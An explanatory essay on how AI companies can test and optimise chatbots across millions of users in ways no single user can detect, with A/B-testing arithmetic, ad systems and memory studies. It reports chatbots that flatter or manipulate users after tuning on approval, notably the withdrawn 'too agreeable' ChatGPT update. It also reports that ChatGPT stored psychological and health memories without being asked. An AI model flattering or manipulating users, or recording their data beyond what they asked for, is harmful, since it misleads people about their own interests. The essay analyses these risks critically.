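# The asymmetry between AI companies and their users: optimising a relationship at scale

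## What is the asymmetry between an AI company and its users?

A person who opens ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude sees one conversation partner, but the company that trains or runs the chatbot is a third party to the conversation. The company can change how the chatbot answers everybody at once and measure what people do differently afterwards, and the user can do neither. This is the asymmetry between AI companies and their users, and it consists of two advantages. The company has an informational advantage because it knows how a change in the chatbot's behaviour affects people on average and by group, which a single user cannot find out. It also has an optimisation advantage because it can try many versions, keep the one that scores best on its metric, and start again from there.

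In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange describes this structure in companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant. In his account, the company shapes the replies through the model's design, its training data, the instructions it runs under, its memory and the policies around it. Users can often choose a companion's name and personality, and they give feedback, but only within limits that the company sets and can change. The companion feels like one partner, but it is usually a combination of models, filters and stored notes, sometimes from several firms, and someone can change any of these parts. Lange's moral conclusions are about relationships, but the three-party structure also exists when someone only wants help with a spreadsheet.

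### How a chatbot gets its manner

A chatbot starts out as a model that predicts text. At that stage, it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions of the same kind. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The company first trains the model to imitate examples of good replies, then trains it by trial and error. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

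Much depends on where the score comes from. A program can check a sum or a piece of code. Nothing comparable exists for tact, warmth or length, so companies ask people to look at two answers and pick the better one. People are too slow to judge every answer that training produces, so engineers build a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices. In the usual version it gives each answer a number, r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

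1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means about a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score higher. This training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without one the chatbot tends to produce strange answers that score well but that nobody likes.

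In an early demonstration of the method at OpenAI, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained a model using the judgements of about 40 contractors. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

Users, as well as contractors, can judge answers. ChatGPT has a thumbs-up button, and an update that OpenAI released and withdrew in spring 2025 steered the chatbot towards answers that would earn a thumbs-up, according to The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025). Companies rarely rely on approval alone. They also write down principles and have other models grade answers against them. But approval measures what a person liked when reading the answer, not how the advice worked out a month later.

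A company can also change how its model responds without training it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and the company can rewrite it in an afternoon. A memory feature stores facts about a user and feeds them into later chats. To choose between versions of any of these, the company can run an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. The company also chooses the measure of success, which might be the share of tasks people complete or an engagement metric, such as how many people come back each day or how long they stay.

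### The argument

The case that all this is a risk to society, and not merely a fact about the software business, needs five premises.

1. The company learns from everyone who uses the chatbot, while each user learns only from their own chats. How wide the gap is depends on what a company can learn and select for that no user can see.
2. The company can select the chatbot's behaviour on the basis of what it learns. The evidence here is what happened when OpenAI tuned ChatGPT on what users liked, together with experiments on how far deliberate optimisation can move beliefs and choices.
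3. What the company selects for can differ from what is good for the user. This turns on when the two sides' interests part. It also turns on whether training on user approval produces manipulation, meaning influence that gets round a person's judgement instead of informing it, even at a company that intends nothing of the kind.
4. Users cannot see the selection or refuse it. Whether they can consent to being tested and tuned on is one issue, and what changes when the product is a relationship, and so hard to leave, is another.
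5. One change reaches millions of people at once. What matters then is what happens to a whole population, including effects too small to show in any single life.

If all five hold, a company could push a very large number of people in a direction that does not serve them, and nobody outside the company would be well placed to notice.

Many ordinary businesses meet some of these conditions. A supermarket chain can see from its sales data how a million shoppers respond to a new shelf layout, which no shopper can, and few people worry about it. Better knowledge, the power to select and a long reach are therefore not enough to make the argument, and the same methods also find clearer explanations and remove rude or useless replies. The argument depends mostly on the claims that the company's interests diverge from its users' and that users can't tell when a change is bad for them. If they could,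 many would switch to a rival, and the company would lose by making the change.

The company's knowledge also has limits. Rob Leathern, a former executive at Meta and Google, told The Washington Post that a mass product requires measuring what users appear to like and giving them more of it, and that the effect of a change on individual users is hard to predict at that scale. Because a good average can hide a small group who are worse off, the company may harm some users without knowing it.

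### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than chatbots. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, published in 1999 by the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, started from the psychological finding that people's errors of judgement are systematic and therefore predictable. Hanson and Kysar argued that competition would push sellers to exploit those errors, whether or not any manager had read the psychology. A firm that happens on packaging or pricing that plays on a common error sells more, and its rivals copy it or lose business. A companion article used the tobacco industry as a central case. Because the mechanism doesn't require anyone to intend the exploitation, it easily extends to a company that simply keeps whichever version of a product tests best.

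Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, extended the argument to online commerce in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). A firm that deals with its customers through a screen can record each interaction and redesign the next one. Calo argues that it can also look for a particular person's weak points, whereas firms in 1999 mostly had to exploit errors that everyone shares.

Social media then became the large-scale example. Recommendation algorithms rank posts and videos by how well they hold attention, and people can end up spending time on them that they later regret. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. The settlement doesn't establish how much harm the platforms did, because the amount reflects what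 Meta would pay to end the case.

The version closest to the present one came from Liesl Yearsley, who ran Cognea from 2007 until IBM's Watson division bought it in 2014. Tens of thousands of developers used the company's platform to make conversational agents. Yearsley's 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, draws on tens of millions of conversations. People talked to the agents longer than to human support staff doing the same job, and volunteered secrets and even passwords. "Every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got," Yearsley wrote. The company could double a client's sales, or increase people's use from a few seconds to an hour or more a day.

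This is a founder's recollection, with no data or comparison groups behind it, and founders tend to believe in the power of their products. The testimony is still useful because Yearsley had seen the company's side of the asymmetry and had no obvious reason to advertise its dangers. Yearsley attributed those dangers to pressure from capital markets and said that the big companies do not have bad intentions. Cognea wrote rules into its systems to keep users' behaviour moving in a good direction, so a company can use this power to serve its users if it chooses to.

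### What chatbots add

A social-media feed mostly selects from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes the reply, so the company's choices extend to wording, warmth and whether to contradict the user. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) argues that dialogue is more persuasive. He compares it to sales, where a good salesperson talks to customers rather than handing them a brochure, earns their trust, finds out their reservations and tries to overcome them. This argument relies on salespeople's experience, and experiments are needed to establish how large the difference is.

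Chatbots also remember what users tell them. OpenAI's assistants called dots, which reached ordinary paying subscribers worldwide in December 2026, "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before the user asks, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. This is useful to someone hunting for a flat or organising volunteers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion apps, finds that memory gives the relationship a shared past and affects whether users experience the companion as the same entity over time. Earlier work it cites found that remembering personal details can lead people to disclose more, though clumsy or mistaken recall can damage trust.

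People also treat chatbots as someone. In early results from an Oxford survey of 2,000 people in the UK, which The Washington Post reported in 2025, more than a third had used a chatbot for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used a general-purpose chatbot, not a companion app. Some people go much further and have an AI companion on a general-purpose chatbot. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studies these users and describes the strategies they use to get their companion back after the company updates the model. The study covers only people who were already attached, so it doesn't measure how common this is, but it shows that a routine update can feel to a user like something happening to a partner.

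Chats are also private, whereas views and likes on social media are largely public, so outsiders have less chance of noticing problems. Micah Carroll, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told The Washington Post that if a chatbot built to please harmed a small fraction of its users, everyone else would see reasonable answers and only the company could detect the harm.

### Two other asymmetries

A company that measures users' reactions and selects on them every week would create this asymmetry even with a fairly unintelligent chatbot. In the essay's first paragraph, Yearsley set aside the prospect of AI smarter than humans to focus on risks that looked more immediate. Cognea's agents were simple programs by today's standards, and the company's advantage came from watching millions of conversations and adjusting. A much more capable model could make each attempt at influence stronger, but it would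 not create the asymmetry if its company never measured or selected on users' reactions.

The other related problem is privacy. A company that holds someone's chats may leak them, sell them or hand them to the police, and privacy law deals with these dangers. The asymmetry is different because a company can learn how a change affects people from totals and averages alone. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for instance, uses aggregated data to show that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. A user whose own use has grown can't tell from their own experience whether that is typical. Deleting one person's history would not remove OpenAI's knowledge of the pattern. The two problems do make each other worse, since personal data lets a company fit the chatbot to the individual, which was Calo's fear.

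### How many people this concerns

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that roughly one in twelve pays. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). It gained 350 million users in twelve months, Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

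AI companies count their users in different ways, and a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' figures with estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm that uses the same method for every app. Sensor Tower's estimate of Gemini's users for May 2026 was about a quarter lower than the 900 million Google announced that month.

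| Chatbot | Company's latest count | Sensor Tower, monthly users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | more than 1 billion monthly, August 2026 | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | no figure given |
| Claude (Anthropic) | none published | 245 million |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million monthly, March 2026 | no figure given |

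Meta has given no newer total for Meta AI. Veiga reports that Muse, Meta's separate agent, launched in August 2026 and had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by October, and that 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps. Even the lower estimates give companies very large groups to experiment on. An A/B test that gave a new version to one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would include 12 million people.

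## What can a company learn and select for that no user can see?

Most A/B tests need fewer than twelve million people. A short formula gives the number needed, which depends on how small an effect the company wants to find. The formula also shows why even a very attentive user could not find the same effect alone.

### How many people a test takes

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot makes people more likely to return the next day. It runs an A/B test and compares the share of people who return with each version. The shares will differ a little by chance even if the new version has no effect, so the company needs enough people in the test to tell a real difference from chance.

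Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the usual rule of thumb. For a yes-or-no outcome such as returning, it is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of people per version, p is the share who normally return, and d is the smallest difference the company wants to be able to detect. The 16 comes from convention. The company accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of finding a difference of size d if there is one. For that, d has to be 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference. The standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n), so n comes to 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², and 2 × 2.8² is just under 16.

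If 50% of users return each day and a new version would raise that to 50.1%, the company needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.001² people, or 4 million, per version to detect the difference. That is a third of one percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so OpenAI could run 150 two-version tests of this size at once without putting anyone in more than one.

A user who could switch between the versions and noted once a day whether they came back would need 4 million days with each version, or about 11,000 years. The table applies the same rule to larger effects, and adds a group of a thousand users who pool their daily records.

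| Effect on the return rate | People per version | One user, testing both versions | 1,000 users, testing both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 2 years | 1 day |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 9 years | 4 days |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 220 years | 80 days |
| 0.1 points | 4 million | 22,000 years | 22 years |

Users would need longer than these times to detect a change. The calculation treats each day as an independent observation, although people's habits make their days similar, and it assumes that someone assigns the versions at random, which only the company can do. Users who compare notes still have a fair chance of noticing a large change, so the company's informational advantage is mostly in detecting small ones.

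Companies in other businesses look for effects this small. *PageLLM* (2025) reports a 0.14% rise in the rate at which people clicked on results in a shopping search engine, detected in a test with more than 10 million users over about a week. *SERM* (2026) reports a 0.0359% gain in the share of people still using a search service after 14 days. But Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when only one idea in ten works, as at Netflix and Booking.com, about 22% of the statistically significant improvements from well-run tests are false. A company therefore knows more about the combined effect of its changes than about the effect of any one of them.

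A user's impressions are much worse evidence than a company's large experiments. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two web pages, with about 80 visitors each, in which the new page supposedly did 337% better. A test that size has about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, and even a statistically significant result would point in the wrong direction almost half the time. Someone who feels that their chatbot has become colder since last week may be right, but they are usually judging from fewer than 80 conversations.

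Changes whose effects nobody can feel are worrying because a company can collect many of them. A single change with an effect of 0.1 points would mean 1.2 million more people a day for a chatbot of ChatGPT's size, but it would hardly matter to any one of them, and it would be odd to worry about that change alone.

### What repeated selection adds

Suppose engineers write ten versions of a chatbot, and each version raises or lowers the return rate by an amount drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected maximum of ten such draws is 1.54s, so picking the best version raises the return rate by that much on average. If the company then writes ten variations on the winner and picks again, it gains another 1.54s on average.

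The number of rounds matters far more than the number of versions in each round. The best of a hundred versions beats the average by only about 2.5s, while testing a hundred versions in ten rounds of ten would produce a gain of 15.4s. If s is 0.1 percentage points, each round of ten adds about 0.15 points, which is too little for any user to notice, but twenty rounds would raise a return rate of 50% to about 53%.

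The calculation assumes that effects add up, that each round's ideas vary as much as the last round's, and that the average idea is neutral. The first two assumptions eventually fail because the easy improvements run out. The third is a problem in a mature product, where most ideas fail. The success rates that Kohavi and colleagues collect range from 33% at Microsoft down to 8% for Airbnb's search. The best of ten ideas may then beat the current version by much less than 1.54s, or not at all. But the low success rates also show that the company's power comes from trying every idea and discarding most of them, because its own experts can't tell in advance which will work.

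This example also assumes that the company can tell which version is best. With 4 million people per version, it would lose about 3% of the gain to chance variation. A user who tried each of the ten versions for a month and kept the one that scored best on the same measure would get about 1% of the gain, which is little better than picking at random.

Meta has published a detailed account of this kind of selection on a chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, with the stated goal of raising engagement. After each release, the team sampled conversations, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, and trained a preference model on the answers. It also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether someone would write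 again within ten minutes, and used some of those predictions to choose examples for the next round of training. Seven of the eight models released to the public did better than the baseline in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth.

As engagement rose, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and people who set up a character presumably want it to stay in character. So Nie and colleagues show that repeatedly selecting for engagement raises it, at least over a week, but they don't show that doing so goes against users' interests.

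Each round of testing may also come to take less work. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents an AI agent that proposes which strategies to test next in recommendation systems. Across three industrial settings, its proposals scored 21% higher than those of the best general-purpose model in the comparison. If agents can supply good ideas quickly, the number of rounds a company can run depends mainly on how long each test has to run.

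### When selection helps the user

None of this says whether users end up better or worse off. To work that out, give each version a second number, its effect on users' welfare, and let ρ be the correlation between the two effects across versions. If both are normally distributed together, a version that is one standard deviation above average on the metric is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average on welfare. The company picks a version that is 1.54 standard deviations up on the metric. The expected change in welfare, in its own standard deviations, is therefore

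1.54 × ρ

The table shows what this means after one round and after twenty, assuming that the average idea doesn't change welfare and that ρ stays constant.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected welfare change, one round | Chance users are better off, one round | Chance users are better off, twenty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.77 | 80% | over 99% |
| 0.3 | +0.46 | 68% | 98% |
| 0.1 | +0.15 | 56% | 75% |
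| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1 | −0.15 | 44% | 25% |
| −0.3 | −0.46 | 32% | 2% |

When the correlation ρ is weak, whether users gain from a single round depends mostly on luck. Over twenty rounds the luck mostly cancels out, and the result depends on the sign and size of ρ. A company that selects for long enough on a metric that is slightly bad for its users will therefore almost certainly harm them, without anybody choosing to. If the metric is slightly good for them, the company will almost certainly help them, and they lose nothing by being unable to see how.

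ρ is a correlation across versions of a chatbot, not across people. Finding that heavy users are happier than light users wouldn't show whether a version that increases use makes people happier. ρ also depends on which ideas the engineers try. When the candidate versions differ in speed and accuracy, the ones that bring people back are probably good for them. Once those gains have run out and the candidates differ mostly in how much they flatter, ρ could fall or turn negative while the metric keeps rising, so a reassuring estimate from a product's first year might not hold in its third.

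A company can also measure users' welfare directly and reject any version that lowers it. But it has to do this for every version it tests, and the rate at which users return doesn't measure their welfare.

### The tools

OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced the purchase of Statsig, whose platform runs A/B tests and feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others. OpenAI, already a customer, said that the platform had "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly" and that owning it would speed up experiments across its products division. Raji, Statsig's founder, had spent ten years at Meta and took charge of engineering for ChatGPT. The deal was worth $1.1 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder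 the CTO*.

In a testimonial on Statsig's website, OpenAI's head of data engineering, Paul Ellwood, credits the software with helping the company reach "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users". Its use has spread since OpenAI bought Statsig. According to OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, teams working on ChatGPT, subscriptions, advertising and "model measurement" rely on it, and it is becoming a company-wide standard. Statsig also named Character AI, which makes a companion app, among the firms it began working with as they tried to connect "model behavior to customer value".

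A testing platform doesn't reveal what its owner is selecting for. The same software lets engineers release a feature to a few people and withdraw it if it is broken, a use the advertisement strongly emphasises.

Outsiders can see a little of the activity. *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web* (2026), by the software engineer Dennis Brotzky, found that ChatGPT's web app used Statsig to run its flags and experiments. RESONEO, a search-marketing agency, archives the list of flags that OpenAI sends to every visitor's browser each day. In October 2026 the list held about 577 switches and more than 350 groups of settings. OpenAI scrambles the names of the switches, so outsiders can see whether a switch is on but not what it is for. Many of the settings with readable names concern login buttons, sign-up forms and billing addresses. A change to the model's manner could happen entirely on OpenAI's servers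 and never appear in the list.

A/B tests teach a company about groups of users, but it can also keep notes on individuals through memory features. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had stored about its users. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them, and 65 of them had memory entries. The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found a request in only 4% of cases, so ChatGPT had started the other 96% unprompted.

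About half of the memory entries (52%) contained something psychological, such as what the person wanted, believed or felt. In one, ChatGPT recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. In another, it recorded that a user relied heavily on its advice because they had little money and limited access to their doctors. About a third of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to store it unless the user asked. Most entries (84%) came directly from what people had written. The rest included guesses. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

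Eighty heavy users are a small and unusual sample, and a keyword search will miss some requests. But a larger study found the same main result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95% of memory entries were saved without the user asking. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes recorded a temporary symptom as a lasting diagnosis.

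Users could read and delete these entries. ChatGPT's newer memory works in the background across many chats, and users can check and correct a summary of it, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. But they can't see how their entries compare with everyone else's, or how people with similar entries react when the chatbot changes. If a company sorted its test results by what was in memory, it could learn whether a warmer manner brings lonely people back more often than it does other people. OpenAI would have the data to do this, but the memory studies contain no evidence that it does.

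A company can get similar information without memory by running a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, over the conversations. Two researchers, Zaman and Hoque, needed only a freely available model and a university computing cluster to analyse the users' side of 179,057 conversations. They found personal health information in 21% of them and gave each conversation a privacy risk score. Companies run classifiers on a much larger scale, and OpenAI has used them to estimate how many of its users show signs of distress. Classifiers can also change how the product behaves. The settings in RESONEO's archive, for example, include a classifier for a "homework helper", with a threshold of 0.5.

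A classifier that looks for something rare can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose one user in a thousand is in serious distress, and a classifier catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 8% of the users it flags are in distress, so a flag is weak evidence about any one person. The classifier is still useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, because false alarms should be about equally common in both groups of users and mostly cancel out. The company can therefore be quite sure that one version increases distress without knowing which users are distressed.

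### Where the company's knowledge runs out

Most tests are short. Meta's ran for a week, which is long enough to see whether people chat more but not whether they have fewer friends a year later. A short test can also favour a version that the company soon regrets, as happened before the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Longer tests are hard to run because the product keeps changing. Meta released eight models in about nine months, so a harm that took half a year to develop would have built up over several of them, and no single test would have caught it.

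Companies look for early signs of later behaviour. For example, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes tests that Pinterest ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of its home feed traffic. One measure was the number of "successful sessions", which correlates with how many days people are active in Pinterest's internal data. This is a reasonable stand-in for whether people will keep using Pinterest, but "long-term" here still means weeks, and the outcome measured is still use of the product.

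Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a new version cuts the return rate of 1% of users by 5 points and raises everyone else's by 0.1 points. The average goes up by about 0.05 points, so a company that looks only at the average sees a small success. If it knew which users to look at, it could find the harm with only 1,600 of them per version, and a random sample of 160,000 people would contain that many. Checking every possible group works less well, because a hundred groups with no real effect will produce about five false alarms at the usual 5% threshold. Pinterest split its results by how established people's use was, which is sensible but wouldn't pick out people who are grieving or in debt.

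Even a long test with well-chosen groups misses some effects. An A/B test relies on one group's version not affecting the other group. Suppose a new version writes better job applications. The people who have it get more interviews, some of which would otherwise have gone to people without it, so the test shows a large benefit. Once everybody has the new version, the total number of interviews may be no higher than before.

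The most basic limit on companies is that they see clicks and text but not how the product affects users' lives. A retention figure counts a person who leaves because the chatbot helped them find a job the same as one who leaves because it wore them out. Users know why they left, so they have better information on this point, at least about themselves. The company can narrow the gap by asking them. Another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, seeks someone to study effects on well-being, learning and social connection by linking usage data to experiments, surveys and outcomes outside the product. A company that did this well could estimate ρ for its own metrics, but its users would learn the answer only if the company published it.

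## When do the company's interests part from the user's?

On an optimistic view, the company's interests rarely part from the user's, so ρ would be positive for any metric a sensible company would choose. People return to a tool that works for them. Dissatisfied subscribers can cancel, and everyone else can easily switch to a rival chatbot, so a company that tuned its product against its users would lose them. Testing also helps users on this view. Even experts guess wrong about most changes, so a company that stopped testing would probably leave its users with worse software.

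In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote, "Our goals are aligned with yours," because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will keep subscribing. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that "often, less time in the product is a sign it worked". It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help people think through a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend rather than answer it for them.

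Some usage figures fit this account. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch. These are the company's own figures, an average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, and a teenager can still get bad advice in under 15 minutes.

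OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But returning shows only that ChatGPT seemed useful to them at the time. This is good evidence that it is useful if people soon find out when they were wrong, but if they find out years later or never, a company can succeed with a product that only seems useful.

### When better data helps users and when it harms them

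*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) turns this point into an economic model. A platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Bad products eventually produce bad news, after which the user won't pay for them, while good products never do. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them hides the bad news for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games that let players win early on.

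The user knows that some products are glossy but can't tell which, so each day without bad news makes the user a little more confident in the product. The platform charges as much as the user will pay, so it raises the price as that confidence grows.

At first the platform knows no more than the user. Then it collects data on many similar people and learns which products will look better to this user than they are. The user doesn't realise the platform knows this, and so doesn't infer anything about a product from the platform's choice to offer it.

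Suppose a good product is worth $100 to the user and a bad one nothing. Half of all products are good, a quarter are bad and glossy, and a quarter are bad but not glossy. The platform has two products, one glossy and one not. The glossy one is certainly bad, and the other is good with probability 2/3. The user can't tell them apart and will pay $50 for either. Without data, the platform would pick one at random, and the user would get a good product one time in three.

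If the gloss fades within days, a platform with data will avoid the glossy product, because the user will soon discover it is bad and stop paying. The platform will first offer the other product, which will probably keep earning money. The user therefore gets a good product two times in three, and both the platform and the user benefit from the data.

If the gloss lasts for years, the glossy product is the safer one to sell, because it can't disappoint anyone for a long time. In the extreme case where the gloss never fades, the price after a time t without bad news is

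$100 × μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(λ + (1 − λ)e^(−γt)))

where μ is the user's initial belief that the product is good (0.5 here), λ is the share of bad products that are glossy (also 0.5), and γ is the rate at which ordinary bad products produce bad news. If that takes a month on average, the user pays $50 at first, $59 after one month and $66 after three, for something worthless.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. The platform's extra knowledge makes users better off if gloss is short-lived enough and worse off if it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise in both cases, so no one can infer from a company's growth which case applies.

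They also show that when gloss lasts, a wider range of products can make users worse off, because the platform is more likely to have something glossy to sell. If one product in four is glossy, as above, the chance of having at least one is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Similarly, the more versions of a chatbot a company tests, the more likely it is that one of them has a false appeal that lasts.

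Whether a company's interests part from its users' depends partly on how far ahead the company plans. A company that needs growth this quarter can gain from superficial appeal that will fade in a year.

The model leaves out rival platforms and assumes that users never become suspicious. The second assumption matters a great deal because users who understood what the platform knew could treat any surprising offer as a trick, and the platform might then be unable to use its knowledge at all. That would protect users from manipulation, but they would also lose the better recommendations.

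### Which case a flattering chatbot resembles

Whether the company's interests part from the user's depends on what the user asked about. If a chatbot praises a program that doesn't work, the user finds out when they run it. If it praises a weak business plan, the founder may not find out for a year, and may then blame the economy. Someone who leaves a partner after a chatbot agreed with everything they said may never find out whether the advice was good, because they can't see how staying would have gone.

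OpenAI described the ChatGPT update it withdrew in spring 2025 as "too agreeable". Flattery that obvious soon stops pleasing users. Mild flattery is a bigger problem, because a company that withdraws only what users complain about will keep the flattery they don't notice. A flattering chatbot is therefore close to the case in which data helps users when they can check its work, as in coding, but closer to the case in which data harms them when they ask for personal advice. OpenAI has said that it is working on measuring long-term usefulness, which is the right remedy if the company then gives up short-term gains that lower that measure.

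### What the company gets paid for

How strongly a company is tempted to exploit lasting gloss depends on how it makes its money.

| Revenue model | What brings in more money | Where interests can part |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | People who join and stay | Seeming useful when the bill arrives; saving on quality that nobody can see |
| Advertising | Clicks and purchases | More visits, and more talk about things to buy |
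| Usage fees | More text processed | Longer answers and more steps than the task needs |
| Companion app | Attachment that leads people to pay | Making it hard to leave |

With a flat subscription, every extra message adds to the company's computing bill but brings in no revenue. The company therefore has a reason not to waste its subscribers' time, which a social network funded by advertising doesn't have. It also has a reason to serve slightly cheaper and slightly worse answers, and a single user can't detect a small drop in quality.

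Usage fees come mostly from businesses that build on a company's models. A business can measure what it gets for its money and switch, so it is better protected than a consumer. However, the person talking to that business's chatbot isn't the one paying. Companion apps have the most obvious conflict, because they sell attachment. But attachment doesn't guarantee a profit. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that Character AI had gone bankrupt.

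OpenAI uses several of these models at once. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, business products, usage fees and advertising, and puts advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. With more than a billion weekly users, that is at most a dollar per user a year. Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month in the US, or $96 a year, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Persuading one free user to subscribe was therefore worth about as much as showing ads to a hundred users. The comparison understates what ads could earn, since they were available in only about 40 countries at the time, but it suggests that in summer 2026 OpenAI still had much more to gain from subscriptions than from ads.

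### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.

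The ads appear below answers, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, only people on the Free and Go plans see them. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or next to conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

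OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the system's design supports this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes ad selection as a separate process, in which a language model interprets the chat and nominates ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system then runs an auction. The separation matters because experiments have found that people often miss advertising that a chatbot works into its answers. Outside researchers have also begun to audit the ads.

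OpenAI uses different data to choose ads in different regions. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) said from the start that the choice depends partly on past chats and past reactions to ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) says instead that the system uses the current topic, rough location and type of device, and draws on earlier activity only if the user opts in. That description fits users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, where personalised ads are "not initially available", according to OpenAI's help page.

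| What OpenAI can use to choose an ad | EEA and Switzerland | Elsewhere, with personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | yes | yes |
| General location | yes | yes |
| Past chats and memory | no | yes, if the user's settings allow it |
| Past reactions to ads | no | yes |
| Contact lists that advertisers upload | OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid them | yes |

Advertisers' use of contact lists would probably surprise users most. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) reports testing the ad system for the news site 404 Media by buying two ads warning users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. Cox described the conversations in which the ads should appear, such as ones about privacy. OpenAI's software also offered to match a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers to ChatGPT accounts. The newsletter *ChatGPT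 Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026) notes that the test used no one's personal data. It therefore shows that almost anyone can get access to this tool, but not how well the matching works.

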